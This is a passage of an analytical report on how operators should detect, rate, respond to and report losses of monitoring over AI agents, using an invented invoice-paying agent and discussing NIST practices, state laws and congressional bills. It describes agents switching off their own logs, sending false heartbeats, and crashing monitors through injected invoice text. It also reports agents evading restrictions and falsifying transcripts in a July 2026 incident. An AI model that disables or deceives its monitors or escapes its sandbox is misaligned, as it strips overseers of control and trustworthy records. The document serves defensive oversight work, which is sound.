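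The Coalition for Secure AI's framework treats monitoring only as a means of detecting something else. Teams rank incidents by "severity, blast radius, regulatory exposure, and patient/customer impact". The framework lists ten types of telemetry and the threats each helps to detect, but neither those threats nor its incident types include a failure of the telemetry itself. Its sample playbooks have the same gap. In the playbook for attacks on an agent's memory, a program monitors new entries, and the next step is to decide whether an entry is suspicious. A suspicious entry leads to a quarantine, and otherwise the procedure ends. There is no third branch for a program that has stopped receiving entries, though one would be easy to add.

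Microsoft's readiness guidance also treats missing telemetry as an obstacle for responders, and none of its criteria for severity depends on it. A document from the company's toolkit for AI agents is different. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* has a separate category for an audit trail that is "compromised or incomplete", and it assigns gaps in the log to one of four levels:

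| Level | Definition | Response within | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | The agent has caused harm or is causing it | 1 hour | Unauthorised financial transactions |
| P1 | The agent has bypassed a policy and could cause harm | 4 hours | Failure of the kill switch |
| P2 | Unusual behaviour, no confirmed harm | 24 hours | Gaps in the audit log |
| P3 | Configuration problem, no effect on users | 1 week | Missing documentation |

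Here a monitoring failure is rated P2 by itself, before anyone knows of harm. But the response is mild. Staff open a tracking issue and schedule a repair for the next development cycle, and the kill switch is reserved for P0 and P1. Within the 24 hours allowed, the invoice agent could take 14,400 unobserved actions. The rating doesn't depend on how long the gap lasts, so ten seconds and ten hours both count as P2. An unauthorised payment would move the case to P0, but only once the company knew of it.

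General cloud security has a stronger rule, with no condition about harm. A logging control from the Cloud Security Alliance requires companies to report failures of the monitoring system and give "immediate notification" to whoever is accountable. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* links the corresponding control in the Alliance's AI catalogue to AU-5, NIST's control on audit logging failures. This makes the case for notifying at least one person look fairly conventional, but it doesn't settle how long a loss must last or whether a partial loss counts.

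### An example with four levels

The following ladder is an example for the invoice company, not a recommended standard, and its numbers are invented. *U* is the estimated number of unobserved actions, adjusted for any backup. Losses of monitoring less than an hour apart count as one.

| Level | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Any loss of monitoring, including planned work | Software notes the start, the end and *U* |
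| 2. Alert the owner | *U* reaches 20, or the loss lasts 24 hours | Call to the employee responsible for the agent |
| 3. Alert senior staff | *U* reaches 200 within seven days | Call to the finance director |
| 4. Emergency | *U* reaches 1,000 in one loss, or there are signs of tampering | Finance director and security team decide at once what the agent may still do |

If nobody can explain the loss after an hour, the level rises by one. Approved maintenance stays at level 1 until its stated end.

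Suppose that in one case the company has no backup, and in another it has a separate monitor that checks everything the agent sends to the bank or to suppliers. That monitor caught 90% of the planted mistakes in a test. In both cases, technicians find a full disk within the hour.

| Time | Actions since 14:00 | Without backup | With backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03 | 30 | *U* = 30, level 2: alert the owner | *U* = 3, level 1: record |
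| 14:30 | 300 | *U* = 300, level 3: alert senior staff | *U* = 30, level 2: alert the owner |
| 16:00 | 1,200 | *U* = 1,200, level 4: emergency | *U* = 120, level 2: alert the owner |

Without a backup, the finance director gets a call at 14:20 and the emergency begins at 15:40. With a backup, the owner learns of the loss at 14:20 and the director would not get a call before 17:20. If technicians hadn't found the full disk by 15:00, the emergency without a backup would have begun then, 40 minutes earlier, and the director would have gotten a call even with the backup working.

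The payment limit changes the times far more. If someone had raised it tenfold that morning, all the thresholds for *U* would have fallen to a tenth of their values. Without a backup, the finance director would then have received a call as soon as the heartbeat alarm went off, and the emergency would have begun at 14:10.

With 18 one-hour outages a year and no backup, the director would get 18 calls. At 50 euros each, they would cost 900 euros, which seems affordable when an agent can spend 200,000 euros in two hours. The gaps in the log that stops for 29 minutes of every half hour would count as a single loss and become an emergency in under two hours.

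The backup's 90% catch rate is the least certain figure in the ladder. If the backup catches only half of the bad actions, *U* at 16:00 is 600 instead of 120, and the finance director should have received a call at 14:40. A company that has never tested its backup should set *c* to zero and use the column for no backup.

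## Continue, restrict or stop: the operator's response

At level 4 of that ladder, the finance director and the security team have to decide what the agent may still do. From mildest to most severe, they can let it continue under backup monitoring, remove some of its privileges or require approvals, let it finish its current tasks but give it no new ones, or stop it.

Suppose the operator decides how to respond at 14:30, and the log and monitor return at 16:00. If the operator does nothing, the agent will make about 30 more payments of up to 5,000 euros each, so as much as 150,000 euros could leave the account unchecked. A system that keeps running when a safeguard fails is called fail-open, while one that stops is called fail-closed.

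| Response at 14:30 | Payments made by 16:00 | Payments waiting at 16:00 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue under backup monitoring | 30, checked by the backup | 0 | The backup misses one bad payment in ten |
| Require approval from one clerk | 9, checked by the clerk | 21 | The agent can still send e-mails |
| Finish current tasks only | Up to 5, unchecked | At least 25 | A misbehaving agent gets another 15 minutes |
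| Stop | 0 | 30 | Late fees and half-finished invoices |

### Backup monitoring and approvals

The company can let all 30 payments go out on time if it has a separate backup monitor that caught 90% of planted mistakes. The backup costs little during the outage because the company has already paid for it. But unless the backup keeps its own records, nobody will be able to reconstruct why the agent made each payment.

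According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, the American agencies that published voluntary practices in October 2026 advise operators to use several monitoring models, ideally from different families, so that the models can check one another. Two different models are less likely to both overlook a forged invoice, but they will still fail together if they read their data from the same disk and it fills up.

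Without a backup, the company could revoke the agent's permission to make payments but let it keep reading invoices and preparing payments for a clerk to approve. At ten minutes each, one clerk can approve nine by 16:00, which costs 60 euros. The monitor can check the other 21 when it returns. If the agent had kept paying, the clerk would have had to check all 30 afterwards, for 200 euros. Approvals save the company 140 euros even in a harmless outage, and they catch a bad payment before the money leaves. They also delay payments, which matters mainly for invoices due that afternoon. The clerk has to compare each payment with the original invoice, because the agent's own summary can't replace the missing log.

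A narrower restriction would hold only payments to new or changed bank accounts. If those make up a tenth of the total, the clerk has three payments to check in 90 minutes. A payment on a forged invoice would probably be among them, but a second payment to a genuine supplier would not.

The bank or the payment system has to enforce the restriction, because if staff only instruct the agent to stop paying, nobody can see whether it obeys. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's workshop report includes credential revocation and "authorization-scoped containment" (containing an agent by limiting its permissions) among the areas that need more attention.

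Removing privileges can protect the company in one way that stopping the agent does not. TechRadar points out that ending an agent's process is not enough if its tokens, which other systems accept in place of a password, stay valid. If the agent had started a second program and given it a copy of the bank token, that program could keep making payments after the agent stopped. Revoking the token would block payments from both the agent and the second program.

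Staff can restrict an agent in part only if the company has kept the agent's permissions separate. If one credential gives access to the bank, the e-mail account and the invoice archive, staff can't revoke access to payments without revoking everything else. A guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners advises against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, according to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*. Companies that follow this advice in order to limit damage can also restrict an agent in part.

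### Finishing current tasks, or stopping at once

An abrupt stop can leave work half done. If staff halt the agent after it has sent a payment but before it has marked the invoice as paid, somebody may later pay the invoice again. Letting the agent finish avoids this, but each payment takes it about 30 actions. With five invoices open, it would need about 150 actions, or 15 minutes, and could pay out up to 25,000 euros unchecked in that time.

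Letting the agent finish its current task is reasonable if the disk is full, but not if somebody has tampered with the log, since a misbehaving agent gets another quarter of an hour and may itself determine when the task counts as finished. The company should therefore set a deadline, perhaps 20 minutes, after which the payment system refuses further payments. For agents whose tasks last for days, being allowed to finish the current task hardly restricts them.

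Stopping the agent at 14:30 prevents the other 900 unobserved actions, provided staff also revoke its tokens. It costs about 1,500 euros in late fees and staff time, and it can't reverse the ten payments already sent. It may also destroy evidence, because the agent's working memory could hold the only remaining record of what it did after 14:00. Technicians should copy that memory before they shut the machine down.

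Requiring approvals is the best first response to an unexplained outage at the invoice company. Approvals protect nearly as much money as a stop does, at much lower cost, and the company can still stop the agent if technicians find signs of tampering. Tampering would raise concerns beyond payments, because an agent that has switched off its own log may have done other things that nobody has thought to restrict.

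The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that a company with poor monitoring may not be able to limit its response to the affected agents. If the invoice company ran five agents and didn't know which had lost their logs, it would have to restrict all five.

### The practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA published the most detailed official advice on when to shut an agent down, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, on 16 October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, an executive order requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The document sets out ten practices in five stages, and National Law Review summarises the steps under each.

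| Stage | Practices | Main steps for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Give agents only the access they need, decide beforehand how to respond to defined scenarios, hold drills, assess risks before starting |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Monitor the model, the software around it, its host machine and the network; keep agents away from monitors and logs |
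| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Keep tamper-resistant logs, stop affected runs automatically, revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before resuming | Rebuild from verified copies, test every safeguard, document the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify those whose systems the agent compromised, meet legal duties, share further details voluntarily |

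The sixth practice includes shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. According to The Vanguard USA, these policies also cover unintended activity and control failures, so an outage is on the same list as misconduct by an agent.

A shutdown policy is a decision made in advance about when to shut down, so it need not require a stop after every missed heartbeat. The four-level ladder would be such a policy if its top level specified when the agent must stop. The agencies do call for ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and for a written control policy with "infrastructure for automated enforcement".

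After an incident, operators should also look for similar agents with the same weakness and, depending on the severity, pause them. In an outage, these are the agents that share the failed equipment. If the invoice agent's log server also stores the records of an agent that orders supplies, the ordering agent is running unobserved too, even if it uses a different model and does different work.

### Control incidents, near misses and plain outages

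Under these practices, an outage can call for a shutdown even if it is not what the agencies call an SI control incident. Such an incident occurs only if an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise controls meant to define its task or ensure human oversight. It can happen in development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. That makes the cause of an outage decisive:

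| Why the invoice log stopped | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| The disk filled up | No, because the agent did nothing uninstructed |
| An employee switched it off to hide a fraud | No, because a person did it |
| The agent switched it off without instruction | Yes, if the action counts as significant, even if every payment was correct |
| Hidden text in a forged invoice told the agent to switch it off | No, because an adversary instructed the agent |

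The last row concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed. A TechRadar article calls this a blind spot, since companies that use agents face such attacks. The agencies make the distinction to separate incidents in which the AI system is the source from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its data is the target. That helps an investigator the following week, but at 14:30 all four causes produce the same empty log, so the invoice company can't base its first response on the classification.

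The agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Under this definition, it is enough that an agent nearly departed from its instructions, even if the departure would have been harmless, whereas the OECD's definition concerns harm that could have happened.

Whether a plain outage counts as a near miss is debatable. The agencies add that near misses may reveal weaknesses in measures meant to "prevent, detect, or respond to" control incidents, and a full disk that stops the monitor does reveal one. On this broad reading, nearly every monitoring outage affecting a capable agent would be a near miss. But the definition requires a risk that the agent will do something uninstructed, and a full disk doesn't normally make that more likely, only harder to detect or block.

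The narrower reading fits the wording better, though it still covers some outages. If the invoice monitor normally blocks two payments a day that the agent had no instruction to make, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 15% chance that the agent would attempt at least one during a two-hour outage, and nothing would stop it. That is a foreseeable risk. There is also a foreseeable risk if the agent tried to open the log's settings during the outage and the operating system blocked it. If the monitor has never blocked anything and the disk simply filled up, the outage is better classed as a fault in the monitoring, which the company should still fix and record.

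### How far the practices apply to deployed systems

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents "on long-horizon tasks with limited human supervision", but they add that the practices "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents". The invoice agent works with little supervision, but its tasks take minutes, and it may not be highly capable in the sense the agencies intended. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying that the guidance is aimed particularly at pre-deployment agents with reduced safeguards and at other high-risk systems that are not public.

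The difference between a developer and a deployer matters most for shutdown. A developer who stops an evaluation loses computing time and some results, while a deployer who stops a service may leave customers without something they depend on. The developer can therefore justify stopping on much weaker evidence, and a deployer who copied the developer's policy would stop too often.

The agencies' advice also needs to cover identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts on other systems. TechRadar notes that identity is not among the layers the agencies want operators to monitor. For the invoice company, it is the most useful layer in an outage, because the bank and the e-mail provider keep records of it even when the company's log fails.

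The practices are voluntary, but the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. If so, a deployer whose agent did damage during an outage may have to explain why it had no shutdown policy, even though the agencies wrote mainly for others. NIST is also planning broader guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part of its updated incident-response guide on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

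### When the agent may start again

Before restarting agents, operators should check that their monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the agents' permissions and the outside addresses they can reach are limited as intended. National Law Review adds that operators should rebuild from verified copies of the model and software, fix any weakness the agent exploited, and confirm that the improved controls would have caught the incident. Operators could test the controls by replaying what the agent did.

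After a loss of monitoring, there may be no record of the incident to replay. The invoice company has no record of the agent's steps between 14:00 and 16:00, so it has to test its response by recreating the failure. Technicians could stop the log on purpose, then check that the heartbeat alarm goes off within three minutes and that the payment system holds the next payment. If they only confirmed that the log was running again, the company would still have the weakness it had before the outage.

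OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows the risk of restarting quickly. It paused evaluations after known misconduct in one of them and rebuilt the compromised service, but its agents were back on the internet a day after evaluations resumed. Repairing a component does not establish that agents can no longer get out, so that has to be verified separately. Because the pause followed known misconduct in an evaluation, the case does not show how companies respond to a monitoring outage alone in a deployed system.

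TechRadar describes a related failure at Anthropic, where a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines with live internet access, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. To find the mistake, someone had to try to reach an outside address from one of the machines, because reading the instructions could not have revealed it.

The agencies also want operators to start or resume training, evaluations and deployments only when senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The invoice company has 18 outages a year, so its directors would soon sign approvals without reading them. National Law Review notes that one risk assessment can cover several runs. Similarly, the directors could approve once a standard procedure for restarting after outages caused by a full disk, and decide case by case only when the cause is unknown or looks deliberate.

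Restarting at full speed can overwhelm the reviewers. If the agent stops at 14:30, about 900 actions will be waiting at 16:00. At its maximum of 60 actions a minute, with new work arriving at ten a minute, the agent would clear the backlog in 18 minutes and take 1,080 actions. A monitor that flags 5% of them would raise 54 flags, which is nearly three hours' work for one reviewer. So for the first few hours after restarting, the agent should run at a speed the reviewer can keep up with.

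### When stopping causes the harm

A fail-closed design is attractive because it doesn't depend on a person responding to the alarm. If the monitor stops reporting, the agent stops when the alarm goes off, so its only unobserved actions are those it took before then. The company also has a strong reason to maintain its monitoring, because every failure interrupts its business.

The first objection is that people may depend on the system. Researchers at George Mason University documented safeguards that created physical dangers, according to Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety*. Some electronic locks are "fail-secure", meaning they stay locked when something goes wrong, to keep thieves out. During fires, electronic door latches failed, trapped people inside and contributed to deaths. In 2023, strict lockout rules on building-control devices,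 meant to defeat password guessing, kept operators out during emergencies.

Other cases in the study involve side effects of security measures rather than deliberate shutoffs. Faulty security patches for Advantech WebAccess, an industrial control program, created ways to bypass its login and forced unplanned downtime. Encryption delayed safety systems that have to react in under 100 milliseconds. Similarly, a monitor that must approve every action slows an AI system down, and in a fast enough process that delay alone could be dangerous.

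These cases show that a safeguard can injure people, but not how often this happens. The researchers mainly coded 292 American policy documents from 2000 to 2025, measuring how often requirements appear in the texts, not what operators do. The documents also come disproportionately from defence and national security.

The count explains how such designs can pass an audit. Among requirements that systems withstand an attack or failure, 87% cite an outside technical standard, and 61% of those citations lead to general IT catalogues such as NIST SP 800-53. The researchers object that these catalogues omit the hazard analysis that physical systems need. NIST SP 800-53 also offers the option of a shutdown when audit logging fails. A hospital could switch that option on for an AI system that recommends drug doses, and satisfy its auditor, without anyone having asked what the nurses will do when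 the recommendations stop.

For physical systems run by computers, the researchers found eight requirements about recovery, and seven of them amount to notifying the government. An operator can meet those seven and still have equipment that can neither run nor stop safely once its software fails.

The second objection is that in a fail-closed design, anyone who can disable the monitor can disable the service. An outsider with little skill could do this by sending the invoice company enough junk invoices to fill the log's disk. The agencies also advise operators to assume that an agent's output may contain exploits aimed at the monitors. For example, an outsider could e-mail a forged invoice containing text that crashes the monitor when the agent copies it into its output, which would halt the company's payments.

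Repeated attacks of this kind also weaken the case for stopping. With the invented rates used earlier, the chance of misconduct during an outage is 1%, which justifies spending up to 2,000 euros on a response, so a stop that costs 1,500 euros is worthwhile. If an outsider makes outages ten times as common in otherwise normal hours, the chance falls to about 0.1% and the justified spending to 200 euros. The automatic stop then costs more than it saves, unless the outsider is causing the outages in order to steal while the agent is unobserved.

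With fail-open, by contrast, a thief who disables the monitor gets an unobserved agent with access to a bank account. The choice depends partly on whether the company has more reason to fear attackers who profit from stopping payments or from leaving them unchecked. Fail-open is the greater risk for the invoice company, because an agent that can spend money attracts thieves. A hospital whose patients need the service every hour has more to lose from fail-closed.

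### Designs between open and closed

Most systems don't have to fail entirely one way. The invoice company could set a separate default for each thing the agent does:

| Action | Default when monitoring fails |
|---|---|
| Reading invoices and preparing payments | Continue |
| Paying a known account | Continue, up to 10,000 euros in total |
| Paying a new or changed account | Hold for a clerk |
| E-mailing suppliers | Hold |
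| Changing its own permissions or log settings | Block |

The cap on total payments reduces the most the company could lose in payments during the outage from 150,000 euros after 14:30 to 10,000 euros, plus whatever left the account before the restriction began. Someone who crashes the monitor can now delay a few payments but not stop them all. The defaults still allow some damage, because an agent that reads invoices unobserved can prepare a bad payment, which the clerk or the monitor, once it is running again, has to catch.

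Independent backup monitoring makes a full stop rarer. If the main monitor and the backup each fail in one hour out of 500, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down for only about two minutes a year. But failures are seldom entirely unrelated. If one outage in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a power cut, they will be down together for nearly two hours a year, a tenth of the original 18 hours. A rule that stops the agent only when both monitors are down would cost the company under 3,000 euros a year instead of 27,000, and an attacker would have to disable two systems to trigger it. Spending on separating the two monitors' power, network and storage will therefore usually reduce stops more than spending on making either one more reliable.

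A manual fallback reduces the harm when the system stops. Suppose five of the 30 waiting payments are due that day. A clerk with separate access to the bank can make them in 50 minutes, which avoids most of the late fees. The clerk needs some practice and a current list of due dates that isn't stored on the failed server. The agencies recommend drills, and working without the agent for an afternoon every few months would show whether staff can still make payments manually.

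For physical equipment, the George Mason researchers want fallbacks that don't rely on software, such as mechanical interlocks and analogue governors, which keep a machine in a safe state even when an attacker controls its computers. They also want operators to show which physical danger each safeguard addresses. They concede that such designs cost more to build and run, and propose federal subsidies. The invoice company can get similar protection from a payment limit that its bank enforces, which holds even if every program at the company fails.

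Some systems have no practical manual fallback. No clerk can take over from an agent that makes 100 trades a second, and stopping it may leave the company with investments that lose value while nobody manages them. The operator could instead have a small, separate program that blocks new trades and gradually sells what the agent holds, following fixed rules that staff have already tested. If even that isn't possible, the operator should limit what the agent may hold before it starts trading.

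## What present laws require to be reported

The invoice company's finance director will probably also ask, on the afternoon of the outage, whether the company has to tell an authority. In December 2026 it almost certainly does not. The American states with AI incident laws place the duty on developers of the most capable models, and the European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems start only in December 2027. Even the companies these laws cover would rarely have to report a loss of monitoring by itself.

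Whether the outage must be reported depends largely on why the log stopped, so this section tests each law on two versions of it. In the first, a disk filled up, and in the second, the agent switched off its own log and monitor without instruction. In both versions there is no known harm and technicians have already found the cause, which makes them easier to judge than the situation the company actually faced at 14:30.

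### The definition that three American states share

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers, the companies that train the most computing-intensive models, to report a "critical safety incident". All three laws define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the legal research institute LawAI. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four categories:

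- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

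A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments narrowed the bill by adding "death or bodily injury" to the categories for model weights and loss of control. Without that change, a developer would have had to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. Losing monitoring to a full disk would still not have counted as loss of control, because an operator that cannot observe its agent can usually still stop it.

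Because the deception category explicitly mentions monitoring, the table applies each of the category's conditions to three cases: the full disk, the invoice agent that switches off its own logs, and a coding agent that a frontier developer uses internally and that also switches off its own logs.

| Condition | Full disk | Invoice agent | Developer's coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses deceptive techniques | No | Only if it hid what it did | Only if it hid what it did |
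| It does so against its developer, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No | Probably not | Yes, if it used deception |
| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The manner demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Doubtful | Arguable |

A monitoring outage caused by a full disk is not a critical safety incident, because the model has done nothing. This holds however long the outage lasts and whatever the model can do. A frontier developer could lose all monitoring of its most capable internal agent for a month this way and not have to report a critical safety incident.

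An agent that switches off its own log comes closer, but it may act openly. For example, it might write in its reasoning trace that logging is slowing it down, then stop the logging program with an ordinary command. It would have subverted the monitoring but arguably deceived nobody. Deception would be much easier to show if the agent also sent false heartbeat signals to keep the alarm from going off.

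Read literally, the definition also excludes an agent that stops a customer from monitoring it but doesn't touch the developer's systems. It covers deception of the developer, aimed at the developer's own controls or monitoring, whereas the invoice agent's log belongs to the invoice company, which is the developer's customer. The wording suits internal deployment much better, where the developer is also the deployer.

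Catastrophic risk is probably the hardest condition to meet. An agent that can pay at most 5,000 euros at a time is unlikely to do a billion dollars of damage. The developer could still learn something alarming from it, since the same model may be running in thousands of other places with wider access. But the developer would have to decide for itself whether one act by an invoice agent "demonstrates" such a risk, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it does not. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises the category as a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. This summary omits the catastrophic risk condition and makes the law sound broader than it is.

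These conditions also concern what the model did and why, and the outage may have removed the best evidence of both. Arnold and Llerena object that without more information, a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or indicates a greater risk to the public. Reporting is supposed to produce that information, so they think it makes little sense to require developers to have it before they report. This is the circularity argument applied to a state's knowledge instead of a company's.

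### The Hugging Face break-in under these laws

Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the July 2026 break-in, a far stronger case for reporting than an empty log. The categories that require harm did not apply. Arnold and Llerena could see arguments both ways on whether the agents' conduct counted as deception. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete their developer's evaluation with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

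The exception for evaluations probably did not help OpenAI. The company had designed its evaluation to draw out hacking skills in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company. They consider catastrophic risk the most difficult condition. Hacking without human direction makes the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in capability, and an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass harm.

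Later evidence, including the falsified transcripts that METR and Redwood Research found, strengthens the case on deception, but it is less clear that this changes the result. A state could argue that a coordinated attack on an outside company demonstrates more than an ordinary gain in capability, but the word "materially" leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

### Deadlines, contents and dates

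California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept them from the public, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) describes a shorter deadline in New York, 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists New York's deadline for an imminent risk of death or serious injury as 24 hours, the same as California's.

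SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so developers have no obligations under it in December 2026.

New York's reporting rule, *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could supply all of that without mentioning how long its monitoring had been down.

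The same section also requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. A long monitoring outage could appear in that summary if the assessment covers it. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, companies have a reason to assess less.

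### The category New York removed

In 2025 New York came closer to covering a monitoring outage alone. A bill published by the New York State Senate defined a "safety incident" to include "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* confirms that the legislature passed the bill with this category included. A failure counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The bill used "critical harm" to mean casualties or damage on a very large scale.

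Under that text, a failure can be reportable even if the model did nothing. A monitor that stops because a disk is full is a failed technical control, but whether the failure is "critical" and demonstrates a higher risk depends on what was being monitored. The invoice company's outage would not have qualified, and the company was not a frontier developer. If a frontier developer had gone a week without monitoring an agent that could copy out its own weights, it might well have had to report the failure.

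The 2025 text also covered a frontier model that acts on its own "other than at the request of a user", subject to the same condition about increased risk. An agent that switches off its log without instruction fits the quoted words, whether or not it deceives anyone and regardless of who owns the log.

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Berman and Oberfield describe her practice of signing bills in return for agreed changes instead of vetoing them. The amending bill repealed and replaced the whole article, and its definition of a critical safety incident has the same four categories as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result as closer alignment with that law. This simplifies compliance for companies that operate in both states, but the amendment removed the provision most likely to require reporting of a loss of monitoring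 that caused no harm.

### Federal law and the bills before Congress

No general federal law requires developers to report a loss of monitoring. In a September 2026 explainer, the broadcaster CNA reports that American developers have no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. However, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, though two hours without a log would hardly ever be material. Every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that misrepresent how safe their systems are, so a company that advertises constant monitoring and hides its outages takes a legal risk even if it has no duty to report them.

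The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is the bill that comes closest to addressing this question. It would require a developer to report when a model's behaviour indicates that it is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards or resist shutdown, even if the attempt causes no harm and poses no catastrophic risk. The developer would have seven days to report from when it knows of the behaviour or reasonably believes it occurred. The bill excludes behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, provided that the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in use.

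The agent that switches off its own log would be a clear case under this bill, because "operators" can include the invoice company and doing it openly would not exempt it. But the duty to report would apply only if the Commerce Department had designated the underlying model as one that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The duty also falls on the developer, who may never learn what happened in a customer's log unless the customer tells them.

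The full disk would not count as behaviour by the model. The bill also covers near misses, which are harmful events that were reasonably likely and failed to happen only through luck or an outsider's conduct. If an unmonitored agent had tried to copy out its weights and a power cut had stopped it, the developer would have to report that. An outage in which the agent apparently did nothing unusual is not a near miss. The Commerce Department could make some monitoring outages reportable without a new law, because the bill lets it add events by regulation if they relate to serious harm to national security or public safety.

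The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (LegiScan, 2026), H.R. 9477, was introduced on 25 June and sent to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill would allow penalties of up to two million dollars against developers, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately, but it would bar the use of a report as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer that filed it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broader bill from July, would restore what California's late amendments removed. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to report unauthorised access to weights, or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The bill's deception category is the same as California's. The 72-hour deadline would start when a developer learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This standard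 is lower than certainty, which an outage can make impossible.

The bill does not define loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary that welcomes the bill, takes the term to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, and asks Congress to confirm this. On that reading, an agent that disables its own monitoring might also count, since it has escaped a restriction its developer put on it. A monitoring failure caused by a full disk still shouldn't count, although a cautious company might report it until the definition is settled.

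The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would require them to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It would therefore not cover an agent that a developer uses only in-house, and it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

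None of these bills had become law by the beginning of December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that House committees had approved had reached the floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to override only weaker state laws. The version introduced in July would have displaced state rules on incident reporting altogether. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

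A proposal for the US military makes reporting depend less on harm than most of these texts do. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a mechanism for Defense Department staff and contractors to report AI systems that operate "outside approved guardrails" or whose performance materially degrades. If a system's approved guardrails include a working monitor, a full disk that stops the monitor could qualify. The proposal covers only systems the department develops, buys or uses.

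### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's main duty to report incidents applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or help run critical infrastructure. The Act does not list paying invoices as a high-risk use. Suppose the company also uses an agent to screen job applicants, and that agent's log and monitor fail for the same two hours.

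*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) gave August 2026 as the expected start of incident reporting. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A company whose AI system for screening job applicants fails in December 2026 therefore does not yet have to comply with the high-risk duties.

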